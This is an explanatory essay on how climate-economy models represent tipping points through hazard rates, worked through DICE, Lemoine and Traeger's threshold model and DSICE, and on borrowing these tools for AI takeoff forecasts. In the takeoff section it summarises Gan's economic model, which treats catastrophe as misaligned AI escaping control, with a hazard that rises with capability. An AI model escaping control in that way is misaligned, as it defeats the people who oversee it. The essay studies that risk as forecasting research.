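# Tipping points in climate-economy models as a guide to modelling shocks in AI takeoff forecasts

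## Hazard rates, climate-economy models and AI takeoff models

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating part of AI research to far exceeding human ability. Researchers build numerical models to estimate when it might come and how long it might last. The models take a path for computing power and research staff as input and calculate when AI will write all of a laboratory's code, when it will run the research, and when it will outperform the best human experts. The input path nearly always rises without interruption. The models don't include shocks such as a war that closes a shipping lane, a blockade that keeps chips from leaving port, or a factory fire.

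Such forecasts describe only worlds without these shocks. Sometimes the forecaster states a condition. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, predicts that AI will surpass human AI researchers by the end of 2035, unless progress "hits a wall" or people slow it on purpose. Hitting a wall here means that growth in computing and staff tapers off around 2030 while laboratories find nothing new worth spending on. This definition does not cover a war that wrecked half the world's advanced chip plants, and the note gives no probability for such a war.

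Economists who study climate change have a similar problem with ice sheets and ocean currents, which may collapse at an unknown date. In some of their models, a sudden, irreversible change can happen at a random time, with a yearly probability that rises with warming. These climate-economy models are a type of integrated assessment model (IAM), which links an economy to another system so that each affects the other. The climate-economy models' treatment of sudden change is the obvious thing for takeoff forecasters to borrow, though a shock to a chip factory differs from the collapse of an ice sheet.

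### Hazard and survival

The basic tool comes from the statistics of waiting times. The hazard rate, h(t), is the probability per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Rodríguez, in *Survival Models*, a chapter of Princeton lecture notes, follows custom in speaking of death and survival, but points out that the same formulas serve for marriages, births and job changes. Adding up the hazard rate over time gives the cumulative hazard:

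H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u) du

The survival probability, S(t), is the chance that the event has not happened by time t. In each short interval dt, a fraction h(t)·dt of the histories that have escaped so far drops out, so S shrinks at the rate h(t), and the solution is

S(t) = exp(−H(t)) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

If a war that cuts off the supply of advanced chips has a constant hazard of 3 percent a year (an invented figure), then after ten years the cumulative hazard is 0.30, the survival probability is e^(−0.30), or 0.74, and the chance that the war has happened is 26 percent. After thirty years the cumulative hazard is 0.90 and the chance is 59 percent. Adding the yearly hazards would give 90 percent, which is too high because it keeps counting the risk in histories where the war has already happened. The cumulative hazard is not a probability and can exceed 1. With a constant hazard, the average wait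 is one divided by the hazard, here about 33 years.

A hazard can also be state-dependent, meaning that it rises or falls with a variable inside the model, such as temperature or AI capability. Suppose the war hazard rises linearly from 1 percent a year to 5 percent over the same ten years. The cumulative hazard is still 0.30 and the ten-year chance of war is still 26 percent, but more of the risk comes later. The chance of war in the first five years is under 10 percent, compared with 14 percent under the constant hazard. That is a large difference for a takeoff that might be over in five years, and a single figure for the ten-year risk would not show it.

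If an event's hazard declines so that its sum over time levels off at 0.69, the event never happens in half of all possible histories. Rodríguez notes that the average waiting time is then undefined, while the hazard and survival functions still work. A forecaster should therefore ask for the hazard of war in each year and be wary of any expected date for it.

Modellers also have to choose what the hazard accrues on. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of racing AI laboratories, separates a state hazard, which accrues for every month that a model of a given capability is in use, from a step hazard, which accrues for every unit of capability gained. A pause in development stops the step hazard but not the state hazard. The same choice arises for the climate, where the hazard could accrue with each year spent at a high temperature or with each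 new fraction of a degree of warming.

These formulas measure how much a forecast leaves out by assuming no interruptions. If a model places a milestone six years away and the hazard of a serious interruption is 3 percent a year, the probability of no such interruption before then is e^(−0.18), or about 84 percent. The forecast doesn't describe the other 16 percent or so of futures, in which the milestone may still arrive, but later or under different owners.

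### Tipping points, regime shifts and passing shocks

A tipping point is a critical level beyond which a small push moves a system into a different state. *Key concepts*, a chapter of the Global Tipping Points Report (Lenton, Abrams and colleagues, 2023), uses the example of leaning back in a chair. If you lean only a little, you fall back upright, but past the balance point amplifying feedback carries you to the floor without any further push. The Greenland ice sheet works in a similar way. As its surface melts, it loses height, which brings it into warmer air and melts it further.

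The change that may follow is called a regime shift, a lasting change in the rules by which a system evolves. *What is a regime shift?*, a page from the online Regime Shifts database, compares the system to a ball in a valley. The ball constantly rolls about without leaving, but it can end up in the next valley if the valley walls slowly wear down or if there is a single very large shock, such as a volcanic eruption.

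A passing shock changes the value of a variable in a model but leaves the equations unchanged. An earthquake that destroys a tenth of a country's machines is a passing shock if the country then rebuilds with its old saving rate and productivity. It is a regime shift if, for example, investors never return. The size of the loss does not determine which kind of shock it is, since even a small loss may last.

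Writers disagree on whether tipping must be irreversible. The entry *tipping point* in the glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, requires that the system not return when the original pressure eases. Lenton and colleagues say only that the impact is often irreversible, and they allow for tipping points that a system can cross in both directions. The usual source of irreversibility is hysteresis, in which the pressure must fall below the level that triggered the change before the system returns. Once lost, the Greenland ice would regrow only in a climate colder than the preindustrial one. Anyone who treats the loss of chip factories as a tipping event has to explain what would play the role of hysteresis.

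### DICE, the standard climate-economy model

The best-known climate-economy model is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which is based on work the economist William Nordhaus did around 1990. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the 2023 version, which advances in five-year steps and is small enough to explain step by step.

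The world makes a single good, Y, from capital K and labor L, with a productivity level A that follows a preset path. Two fractions then come off the top, leaving net output Q:

Y = A K^γ L^(1−γ)

Q = (1 − Λ)(1 − Ω) Y

Ω is the fraction that climate damage destroys, and Λ is the fraction spent on cutting emissions. People consume part of Q and invest the rest. Next period's capital is this period's capital, minus wear and tear, plus that investment.

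Production releases carbon dioxide:

E = (σY + land emissions)(1 − μ)

Here σ is the carbon released per unit of output, which initially falls by 1.5 percent a year without any policy, and μ is the share of emissions that policy prevents. Preventing them costs a share of output Λ = θ₁μ^θ₂, where θ₁ is the share needed to eliminate emissions entirely. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate θ₁ at 11 percent in 2020 and 2.7 percent in 2100, so eliminating emissions later takes a smaller share of output.

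The carbon flows into four reservoirs that drain at different speeds. As total emissions rise, land and sea absorb a smaller share of each new ton, so more of it stays in the air. Carbon in the air traps heat in proportion to the logarithm of its concentration, so every doubling adds the same 3.93 watts per square meter. Temperature responds with a delay, through one fast and one slow component, and a doubling eventually causes 3 °C of warming.

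The damage function closes the loop. With T for warming above the preindustrial level,

Ω = ψ₁T + ψ₂T²

Barrage and Nordhaus assume that damage rises with the square of warming, with no step at any temperature. Damage reaches 3.1 percent of output at 3 °C and 7.0 percent at 4.5 °C. Of the 3.1 percent, 1.6 points come from published studies of climate damage, 0.5 from Barrage and Nordhaus's judgment about what those studies omit, and 1.0 from an estimate of the cost of tipping points.

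One more equation gives the model its purpose. An imagined decision-maker, the social planner, chooses how much the world saves and how far it cuts emissions in every period, so as to maximize total welfare:

W = Σ L(t) Π(t) c(t)^(1−φ) / (1 − φ)

Consumption per person, c, counts for less at the margin the richer people are (φ sets how fast this happens), and the discount factor Π makes later welfare count for less than present welfare. Cutting emissions takes consumption away today and gives some back later through smaller damage. The planner's answer in the 2023 version lies some way between current policy and a strict limit of 2 °C, as results from Barrage and Nordhaus show:

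| Scenario | Emissions cut in 2050 | Emissions cut in 2100 | Warming in 2100 | Damage in 2100 (share of output) | Social cost of carbon, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 10% | 22% | 3.6 °C | 4.4% | $66 |
| Planner's optimum | 39% | 84% | 2.6 °C | 2.3% | $50 |
| Limit of 2 °C | 55% | 99% | at most 2 °C | 1.4% | $75 |

The last column gives the social cost of carbon (SCC), the present value of the damage done by emitting one more ton of carbon or, as here, carbon dioxide. It is in 2019 dollars. One could calculate it by running DICE twice, the second time with one extra ton emitted in 2020. The world in the second run is very slightly warmer for a long time and consumes very slightly less. The SCC is the sum of those yearly differences in consumption, discounted to the present. In practice the solver computes it directly, as the ratio of the marginal values of emissions and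 capital. In *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, Cai (2025) explains that the optimal carbon tax equals the SCC, because the planner keeps cutting emissions until preventing the last ton costs as much as the harm it would do.

The figure depends heavily on the discount rate. Barrage and Nordhaus get $32 at a constant rate of 5 percent a year and $485 at 1 percent. Much of the apparent disagreement about climate damage comes from differences over that rate.

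### Why standard DICE has no random events

For a given set of inputs, DICE produces exactly one future. *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change*, which used the 2013 version, describes the planner as having perfect foresight, meaning that it chooses saving and emissions with full knowledge of later abatement costs and damage. Such a planner would foresee any ice sheet collapse included in the model.

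Barrage and Nordhaus defend the simplicity because they want a model that readers can understand and computers can solve. They argue that for broad questions about consumption now versus later, more detail often adds little. Including a collapse that may come in any period does make a model harder to solve. The planner then needs a rule for what to do at every combination of capital, carbon and temperature, both before and after the collapse, instead of the single plan that is enough under perfect foresight. DSICE, the stochastic extension of DICE that Cai helped to build, requires this extra computation because it includes a random tipping date.

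The 2023 version accounts for some risk through the discount rate, which Barrage and Nordhaus adjust for uncertain growth and for the riskiness of climate investments. However, it includes tipping points only as the smooth extra 1 percent at 3 °C. Averaging in this way can understate the harm from rare, large losses. A certain loss of 1 percent of consumption and a one-in-fifty chance of losing half of it have the same expected loss. But with a logarithmic utility function, a common textbook choice, the gamble reduces expected welfare by about 38 percent more, because each further loss does more harm when consumption is already low. Averaging also removes the date of the event, so the model can't show how policy should differ before and after it. Barrage and Nordhaus concede that their quadratic curve does not reflect concerns about threshold damage and is a poor guide above 4 °C.

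Cai distinguishes parameter uncertainty from risk, a distinction that also matters for AI forecasts. Parameter uncertainty means that a number has a fixed value nobody knows, such as how much warming a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide causes. Risk means that random shocks can occur in each period. A modeller can account for parameter uncertainty by running a deterministic model a thousand times with different settings, but none of those runs will include an unexpected shock.

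### What a takeoff model computes

Like DICE, a takeoff model is a feedback loop expressed as equations. In DICE, more output causes more warming, which reduces output, so the loop is dampening. The loop in a takeoff model is amplifying because better AI speeds up the research that improves AI.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reduces it to a few lines. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI systems, meaning how much research labor they supply per unit of computing, and let C be the amount of computing available for research. Research labor is then the product CA. A standard equation from growth economics turns labor into progress:

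dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The constant δ is the productivity of a unit of research labor. The exponent λ, at most 1, accounts for researchers getting in each other's way. When it is below 1, doubling the labor less than doubles the progress. The exponent β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. With C constant, efficiency grows exponentially if λ equals β, and more slowly than that if β is larger. If λ is larger, growth keeps accelerating, and in the model A reaches infinity at a finite date.

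Nobody takes the infinity literally. Ord further objects that each trip around the loop takes time. Training a new model or building a faster chip takes months or years. An infinite jump cannot occur unless that time shrinks toward zero quickly enough, however large the gain from each trip. Growth could still be faster than exponential.

There is also a dispute about what A should measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that if only efficiency mattered, a large enough group of first-year students would do better AI research than a leading researcher, which is hard to believe. It therefore separately models the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

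METR's note handles this with a variable f, the fraction of AI research tasks that AI has automated. Human staff concentrate on the remainder, so if f is one half, their work on each remaining task doubles. Progress in software efficiency S (here no longer the survival probability) is

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α C^ζ S^(1−β)

where L is human labor, and f climbs along an S-shaped curve as effective compute, the product of C and S, increases. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so a laboratory can raise it by buying chips or by writing better software. The middle forecast is that AI will have automated more than 99 percent of AI research by late 2032.

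The modeller supplies L and C as inputs to these equations. Computing grows 2.6-fold every year until 2029 and more slowly after that; human labor doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10 percent a year. METR draws the other parameters at random and runs the model many times, producing a broad spread of dates. In Cai's terms, the whole spread is parameter uncertainty. Some runs are slow because ideas quickly get harder to find, but none is slow because of a shock such as a war in 2028.

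Larger models share the same basic loop. They include the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which METR's note simplifies, and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which is labelled an integrated assessment model and adds an economy that pays for the chips.

In Ord's equation, an interruption to computing would enter through the factor C^λ, which multiplies the whole right-hand side, so a change in computing speeds up or slows down everything at once. If C is permanently halved and λ is 0.5, every later stage takes 1.41 times as long, and a year of remaining takeoff becomes seventeen months. Writers on takeoff usually define a software-driven intelligence explosion as a loop that keeps accelerating even with no growth in computing or in human researchers. This definition doesn't cover a shrinking compute stock, meaning fewer working AI chips than the year before. A loop that keeps accelerating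 when the stock is constant may still slow down badly when it shrinks.

Hazard rates already appear in the literature on AI takeoff, but for a different event than a hardware shock. Gan models the risk of a catastrophe, which Gan understands as misaligned AI escaping control. The hazard rises with capability and falls as safety research accumulates. In the main scenario, takeoff lasts 18 months and the cumulative hazard is 1.39, which implies a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan presents these as illustrative inputs and does not estimate the risk. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months. The stock of computing doubles every six months whatever else happens. Gan's model shows that a state-dependent hazard fits easily into a takeoff model, although Gan does not apply one to hardware.

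A takeoff forecaster can borrow the survival formula from climate-economy models, since it holds for any event. It is less clear that the rest of their treatment of sudden change carries over. Physics links the melting of an ice sheet to temperature, but there is no equally firm link between AI capability and a war over chips, and it is arguable whether greater capability would make such a war more or less likely. People can also rebuild a factory, whereas an ice sheet does not grow back on any timescale that matters to an economy. Finally, the planner in DICE chooses a policy, while most takeoff modellers only want to predict what will happen.

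## Lemoine and Traeger: a tipping point at an unknown temperature

The planner in DICE faces no surprises. In *Watch your step*, the economists Lemoine and Traeger (2014) added a possible tipping point to the 2007 version of the model. There may be a threshold somewhere above the present temperature, and crossing it changes the climate permanently. Nobody knows where it lies until the world has crossed it. This is an unknown-threshold model, in which the event happens when a variable first passes a fixed but unknown level. The planner has some control over the risk, because each decision about emissions affects how far the temperature rises beyond levels already reached.

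Two working papers came before the article and describe the method in more detail. Lemoine and Traeger (2011), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, compared four kinds of tipping point in a model where temperature responded to carbon dioxide without a separate delay. Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, kept two of the four and restored the delay. The figures below come from the 2012 paper unless otherwise noted.

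### The hazard of the next step

Suppose the world has warmed to a temperature T_t without tipping. The threshold must then lie higher, between T_t and an upper bound T̄, and the model treats every level in that range as equally likely. If next year's temperature is T_{t+1}, the world tips when the threshold happens to lie in the strip between T_t and T_{t+1}. The probability is the width of the strip divided by the width of the whole remaining range:

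h = (T_{t+1} − T_t) / (T̄ − T_t)

Lemoine and Traeger write the hazard as

h(T_t, T_{t+1}) = max{0, (min{T_{t+1}, T̄} − T_t) / (T̄ − T_t)}

The two expressions agree whenever the temperature rises and stays below the bound. The "max" sets the hazard to zero when the world cools, and the "min" keeps it from exceeding 1 if a step overshoots the bound. Strictly, T_t should be the highest temperature so far, but the current temperature works because warming in the model rises to a single peak and then declines. A single hot year does not count as a new high, since crossing the threshold depends on the underlying trend and not on yearly fluctuations.

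With a bound of 4.2 °C, a step from 1.0 to 1.2 °C covers 0.2 of the remaining 3.2 degrees, so the hazard is 6.25 percent. If the world then stays at 1.2 °C, the hazard is zero in every later year. Further steps of the same size become more dangerous:

| Step | Range left before the step | Hazard of the step | Chance of no tipping since 1.0 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.2 °C | 3.2 °C | 6.25% | 93.75% |
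| Staying at 1.2 °C | 3.0 °C | 0% | 93.75% |
| 1.2 to 1.4 °C | 3.0 °C | 6.7% | 87.5% |
| 2.0 to 2.2 °C | 2.2 °C | 9.1% | 62.5% |
| 3.0 to 3.2 °C | 1.2 °C | 16.7% | 31.25% |
| 4.0 to 4.2 °C | 0.2 °C | 100% | 0% |

In continuous time the hazard rate becomes h(t) = (dT/dt) / (T̄ − T) while the temperature is rising. Adding it up from a starting temperature T₀ gives a cumulative hazard of ln[(T̄ − T₀) / (T̄ − T)], and the survival probability is

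S = (T̄ − T) / (T̄ − T₀)

The chance of tipping depends only on the highest temperature reached. Warming twice as fast doubles the yearly hazard but halves the number of years, so the chance of tipping on the way to 3 °C is the same whether the warming takes thirty years or three hundred.

For the main runs, Lemoine and Traeger set the upper bound at 4.27 °C above the 1900 level. The world had warmed by 0.73 °C by 2005, so the expected threshold at that date was halfway between the two, at 2.5 °C. They chose this expected threshold to fit the political goal of 2 °C and a review of climate risks that put 2.5 °C near the top of the range where large abrupt changes become a significant risk.

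The bound need not mean that tipping is certain if the world warms enough, because the planner would not let warming reach it. Even with no tipping point in the model, warming peaks at 3.33 °C under the best policy. The probability that the threshold lies above that peak can equally well represent the possibility that no threshold exists. As of 2005, that probability is about 27 percent, since 0.94 of the 3.54 degrees in which the threshold could lie are above the peak.

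### What the planner learns from a safe step

Each increase in temperature that doesn't trigger the tipping point rules out part of the range and spreads the same total probability over what remains. In the example, the density at 1.0 °C is 1/3.2, or 0.31 per degree. At 1.2 °C it is 1/3.0, or 0.33 per degree, and the expected threshold has risen from 2.6 to 2.7 °C. The planner now knows that 1.2 °C is safe, but the next 0.2 °C of warming is more likely to cross the threshold than the last 0.2 °C was.

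That second conclusion depends on the shape of the prior, the probabilities the planner starts with. Under the uniform prior, the threshold has to be somewhere below the bound, so the next step gets riskier as safe warming leaves fewer temperatures where the threshold could be. Under an exponential prior, which has no upper bound, every further tenth of a degree would carry the same risk however far warming had already gone. Under a prior with a heavier tail than that, a long safe history would make the next step less risky. In *Tipping the Climate Dominoes*, a draft that extends the model to three tipping points, Lemoine and Traeger (2014) defend the uniform prior by arguing that climate science cannot yet show one temperature to be a more likely trigger than another close to it. This is a fair reason to treat neighboring temperatures alike, but it does not help much in choosing the bound.

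The results vary considerably with the bound, which Lemoine and Traeger varied from 3 °C to 9 °C. At 3 °C, the strongest tipping points raise the best carbon tax for 2015 to as much as $16.50 per ton of carbon dioxide, compared with about $10 when the planner faces no tipping point, and warming peaks just above 2.5 °C. As the bound rises, each degree of warming carries less risk, and the best policy moves closer to what it would be without a tipping point.

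Learning also affects the tax. *The optimal carbon tax with a tipping climate and peak temperature* (Wiskich, 2019) puts the same kind of threshold into a different climate-economy model and compares a planner who notices tipping at once with one who never finds out whether it has happened. Knowing that the world has not tipped lowers the informed planner's tax, because that planner doesn't have to allow for the possibility that the damage is already under way.

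### What happens after the threshold

Many earlier models of climate catastrophe subtracted a preset amount of welfare when the catastrophe occurred. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, a tipping point instead changes a climate parameter, and the model calculates the resulting loss. They study two tipping points, each at three strengths. Each run contains only one tipping point, and the planner knows its effect in advance.

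One tipping point strengthens the feedbacks that amplify warming. For example, permafrost might release methane, or retreating land ice might expose darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. In the model, climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, jumps from 3 °C to 4, 5 or 6 °C. The other tipping point weakens the carbon sinks, the oceans, soils and forests that take carbon dioxide out of the air. The sinks then remove carbon dioxide 25, 50 or 75 percent more slowly, so each ton emitted stays in the air longer.

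Neither event reduces output immediately. If climate sensitivity doubles to 6 °C, the same amount of carbon dioxide eventually causes twice as much warming. Damage in the model rises with the square of warming, so it eventually quadruples if nobody responds. But the planner responds by cutting emissions more, so the cost of tipping includes both those cuts and the damage they don't prevent.

To calculate this cost, the model needs two value functions. V₁(S) is the greatest welfare the planner can still achieve after tipping, starting from a state S that consists of capital, carbon dioxide, temperature and the date. V₀(S) is the same quantity before tipping. Since nothing more can tip afterward, Lemoine and Traeger solve for V₁ first and then insert it in the equation for V₀:

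V₀(S_t) = max { u(c_t) + β_t E[(1 − h) V₀(S_{t+1}) + h V₁(S_{t+1})] }

Here u is the welfare from this year's consumption, β_t is the discount factor, and E averages over random yearly fluctuations in temperature. The maximum is over consumption and emission cuts. The loss from tipping, V₀ − V₁, depends on when the world tips and how well it has prepared.

An extra ton of emissions therefore has two costs that it would not have in ordinary DICE. With e for emissions, they are

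(∂h/∂e)(V₀ − V₁) + h(∂V₀/∂e − ∂V₁/∂e)

Lemoine and Traeger call the first term the marginal hazard effect. The extra ton makes tipping a little more likely, and tipping reduces welfare by V₀ − V₁. At 1.2 °C in the example, an additional hundredth of a degree next year would raise the probability of tipping by a third of a percentage point. The second term, the differential welfare impact, arises because a ton may do more harm in a world that has tipped than in one that has not. It is negligible because the yearly hazard is small. Today's emissions have a larger effect than either term through the risk in later years, because carbon dioxide remains in the air and the temperature responds slowly.

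Outside the climate, the differential welfare impact can be large, and it can even be a benefit. Lemoine and Traeger give the example of a heavily indebted state whose next loan might frighten investors into demanding much higher interest. If the government expects creditors to forgive part of its debt after such a crisis, borrowing more beforehand becomes cheaper, and the government has less reason to avoid the crisis.

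### Effects on the carbon tax and on peak warming

Without a tipping point, the best carbon tax in 2015 is about $10 per ton of carbon dioxide. The strongest feedback tipping point raises it to $13.50, and the strongest sink tipping point raises it to $14. According to Wiskich, the increase in the published article is between 25 and 40 percent. Near-term emissions change only modestly, and most of the effect comes later. Lemoine and Traeger found that the proportional increase in the tax is largest shortly after 2050 for the sink tipping points and shortly after 2100 for the feedback tipping points.

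The timing differs because the planner can respond differently to the two events. If the feedbacks strengthen while the air still holds little carbon dioxide, the planner can avoid most of the extra warming by cutting emissions sharply, but once the stock is large, even drastic cuts come too late. The loss from this kind of tipping and the tax that guards against it therefore both grow as carbon dioxide accumulates. Weakened sinks cause large losses even early on, because carbon can for a time flow back from land and ocean into the atmosphere whatever the planner does.

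The next table shows how far the planner lets the world warm if the temperature never crosses the threshold. The last column applies the survival formula to the rounded peak temperatures (3.33 °C in the first row), starting from 0.73 °C in 2005.

| Tipping point the planner expects | Peak warming | Peak carbon dioxide (parts per million) | Chance of ever tipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 °C | 637 | 73%, if a threshold exists after all |
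| Feedbacks, weakest | 3.0 °C | 592 | 64% |
| Feedbacks, strongest | 2.8 °C | 560 | 58% |
| Sinks, weakest | 3.2 °C | 617 | 70% |
| Sinks, strongest | 3.0 °C | 588 | 64% |

The largest reduction in peak warming is 0.5 °C, which is also the figure in Lemoine and Traeger's published article. Even so, the planner accepts a high chance of crossing the threshold. In the earlier version of the model, which used a slightly different bound of 4.33 °C, Lemoine and Traeger calculated that a planner unaware of the threshold had a 68 percent chance of ever crossing it. A planner who took the threshold into account had a 46 to 61 percent chance, depending on the kind of tipping point.

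In preliminary runs of that earlier version, Lemoine and Traeger found that a planner who knows where the threshold is always stays below it if it lies at 2.5 °C or higher. When 2.5 °C is only the expected value, there is no single temperature the planner would stay below regardless of cost, and the planner reduces the risk only partially.

In a variant of their model where temperature responds to carbon dioxide without delay, Lemoine and Traeger found that the best policy holds temperature constant for most of a century. One might expect this plateau because the hazard vanishes once warming stops. Warming beyond the highest temperature already reached would reopen the risk, while cooling would cost more than it saved. The full model has no such plateau. Its temperature stops rising only after carbon dioxide has begun to fall, and holding temperature level would then require emissions to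 rise again, which is usually not worthwhile. Wiskich found a long plateau even with a delay in the climate, so whether one appears depends on the model.

### Distrust of the probabilities

The uniform prior is a guess, and a planner might reasonably give more weight to a danger with guessed odds than to one with odds known from long records. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. In the 2012 paper, a parameter γ measures the planner's aversion to uncertainty about the threshold. At γ = 2 it equals the planner's aversion to ordinary risk, so the planner treats the two kinds of uncertainty alike. Lemoine and Traeger tested values of γ up to 100.

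For the middle-strength tipping points, even this extreme value increases the carbon tax in 2015 by only 6 percent, and the tax in 2050 by 12 percent for the feedbacks and 7 percent for the sinks. Peak warming changes by less than 0.2 °C. The yearly hazard is so small that the planner's attitude to it makes little difference.

Ambiguity aversion isn't guaranteed to raise the tax, either. An ambiguity-averse planner pays extra to reduce a small hazard, but if the hazard is large and expensive to reduce, the planner may prefer to save the money for the world after tipping, where it will be needed more. Lemoine and Traeger later published this part of the work separately in *Ambiguous tipping points* (2016), where ambiguity aversion again raises the tax in the climate model.

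### Is a temperature safe once the world has reached it?

The main objection concerns the zero in the second row of the first table. Lontzek, Cai and Judd (2012), in *Tipping Points in a Dynamic Stochastic IAM*, object that threshold models in general treat any temperature the world has already reached as permanently safe. In their view, such models have no true hazard rate. In their own model, DSICE, tipping can occur at any time, even while the planet is cooling, so the hazard persists at a constant temperature. Lontzek, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastic integrated assessment of climate tipping points indicates the need for strict climate policy*, add a physical reason. Even if scientists knew a threshold exactly, natural climate variability could push the system over it at a range of dates and global temperatures.

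The probability of tipping next year, given no tipping so far, is well defined in both models, so the complaint about the term "hazard rate" goes too far. In the threshold model, that probability is zero when warming stops. The models differ in the source of the uncertainty. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, the threshold is a fixed temperature and all the uncertainty comes from not knowing it, so further warming without tipping removes some of that uncertainty. In DSICE, tipping is random, and a year at 2 °C without tipping gives no information about the next year at 2 °C. Lontzek and colleagues concede that the climate may be deterministic and that their random process represents ignorance about a system too complex for one global temperature to describe. That complexity is also the best argument for some remaining hazard at a constant temperature, because the ocean and the ice keep changing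 after the global average has settled.

The same choice arises for a war over AI chips. If a rival state would attack as soon as AI capability passed a fixed level known only to its leaders, the threshold formula would apply with capability in place of temperature, and the risk would be a step hazard in Gan's sense. If a collision at sea could start the war in any year, the model would need a hazard that persists during a pause.

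Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2025), in *Climate tipping is not instantaneous*, point out that a system can pass its threshold and still recover if the temperature comes back down soon enough. Slower systems allow more time for this, so an ice sheet may tolerate an overshoot that a faster system would not. The survival formula ignores how long the peak lasts, since it depends on peak temperature alone.

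A separate dispute concerns what tipping does. Lontzek and colleagues describe an instant rise in climate sensitivity, or an instant weakening of carbon sinks, as "scientifically questionable". Thawing permafrost and dying forests take decades or longer. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (Cai, Judd and Lontzek, 2015) also cites the 2014 article as an example of models in which the full impact comes at once and the planner knows its size beforehand. The planner in the 2014 article does know the size beforehand, and the parameter does change at once, but the economic loss builds up as the world warms.

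Lemoine and Traeger anticipated part of this criticism. They call each of their tipping points an extreme case and say the scientific literature gives no clear guidance on how to represent one in such a simple climate model. They wanted to see how different kinds of change affect policy. This is a reasonable defense of the comparison between feedbacks and sinks, but it supports the exact dollar figures less well.

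Lemoine and Traeger's follow-up work kept the same hazard formula but added a tipping point that affects the economy more directly, by making damage rise with the cube of temperature instead of the square. In the draft, this tipping point alone adds $2.40 to a 2015 tax of $5.70, while the feedbacks add $1.50 and the sinks add $1.10. All three together raise the tax to $11. In the published version, Lemoine and Traeger (2016) report that the three tipping points nearly double today's best tax, lower peak warming by about 1 °C, and raise the cost of delaying the best policy until mid-century by almost 150 percent.

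## DSICE: tipping at a random time, with damage that builds up slowly

In DSICE, unlike in Lemoine and Traeger's model, the risk of tipping continues after warming stops, and the damage from tipping builds up over decades or centuries. Versions of DSICE differ in how many tipping events can occur and in the social planner's attitude to risk.

### A yearly chance that depends on temperature

DSICE keeps the economy, carbon cycle and climate of DICE but moves forward one year at a time. It adds a switch that is off before tipping and on afterward. Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2017), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risk*, give the probability that the switch turns on in a given year as

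p = 1 − exp(−λ · max{0, T − T₀})

T is the warming in that year, and T₀ is a floor below which tipping cannot happen. Each degree above the floor adds λ to the hazard (this λ is unrelated to the exponent in Ord's equation). The formula is the survival formula for a single year, with a state-dependent hazard of λ(T − T₀). Lontzek and colleagues (2015) set the floor at 1 °C and λ at 0.0025, so the yearly chance of tipping is 0.25 percent at 2 °C and 0.5 percent at 3 °C.

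The cumulative hazard is λ times the number of degree-years above the floor, where one degree-year is a year spent one degree above it. A century at 2 °C adds 100 degree-years, which gives a cumulative hazard of 0.25 and a 22 percent chance of tipping.

The speed of warming also matters in DSICE, unlike in the unknown-threshold model. If the temperature rises evenly from 1 °C to 3 °C, the chance of tipping on the way is 7 percent when the rise takes thirty years and 53 percent when it takes three hundred, because the world spends ten times as long in the dangerous range. A planner in DSICE therefore has a reason to bring the temperature back down after it peaks, because the chance of tipping in any given year is lower when the world is cooler.

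### Three phases

A tipping event has three phases. Before the trigger, which comes at a random time, the event does no damage. During the transition, damage increases by the same amount each year until it reaches its final level. In the last phase, damage stays at that level forever. Modellers call this an absorbing state because the model can enter it but never leave. The trigger is also irreversible, so cooling the planet afterwards does not stop the damage from growing to its final level.

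With J for the share of output lost to the tipping event, J̄ for its final level and Δ for the yearly increase, the damage after the trigger follows

J next year = min{J + Δ, J̄}

and the share of output that remains after all climate damage is

(1 − J) / (1 + π₂T²)

The denominator represents the smooth damage in ordinary DICE. In the main case of the 2015 article, J̄ is 10 percent and the transition time is 50 years, so Δ is 0.2 percentage points a year. At 3 °C, smooth damage alone reduces output by 2.5 percent, and the total loss reaches 7.4 percent 25 years after the trigger and 12.2 percent after 50 years.

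In the 2017 paper, Cai and colleagues made the transition random as well. Damage rises through four stages, each of random length. The final loss takes one of three values, and the planner learns which one only when the event begins. In one simulated history, the world tips in 2146 and loses 7.7 percent of output within 38 years. In another, it tips in 2102 and loses 2.3 percent over 69 years.

The computer finds the planner's rule by starting in a year so distant that discounting makes its value almost irrelevant, then working backward one year at a time to the present. Lontzek and colleagues then ran the model forward 10,000 times with different random draws to get a distribution of tipping dates and carbon taxes.

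### Inferring the hazard from experts

Nobody can measure λ directly, so the modellers took it from a survey of climate scientists that Kriegler and colleagues published in 2009. *Stochastic integrated assessment of climate tipping points calls for strict climate policy*, the manuscript version of the 2015 article by Lontzek, Cai and colleagues, explains the calculation. Fifty-two experts gave ranges for the probability that various tipping events would begin by 2200 under low, medium and high warming. Five events had enough answers to use: a reorganization of the Atlantic overturning circulation (the current system that carries warm water north), the loss of Greenland's ice, the breakup of the ice sheet in West Antarctica, the death of much of the Amazon rainforest, and a change in El Niño (the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific).

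For the medium scenario, the experts' probabilities for at least one of the five ran from 37 to 100 percent. Lontzek and colleagues cut off the top of the range at 90.55 percent (a probability of 100 percent would imply an infinite hazard) and took the midpoint, 63.78 percent, for a world that is 3 °C warmer in 2200 than in 2000. The survival formula turns this into a cumulative hazard:

H = −ln(1 − 0.6378) = 1.02

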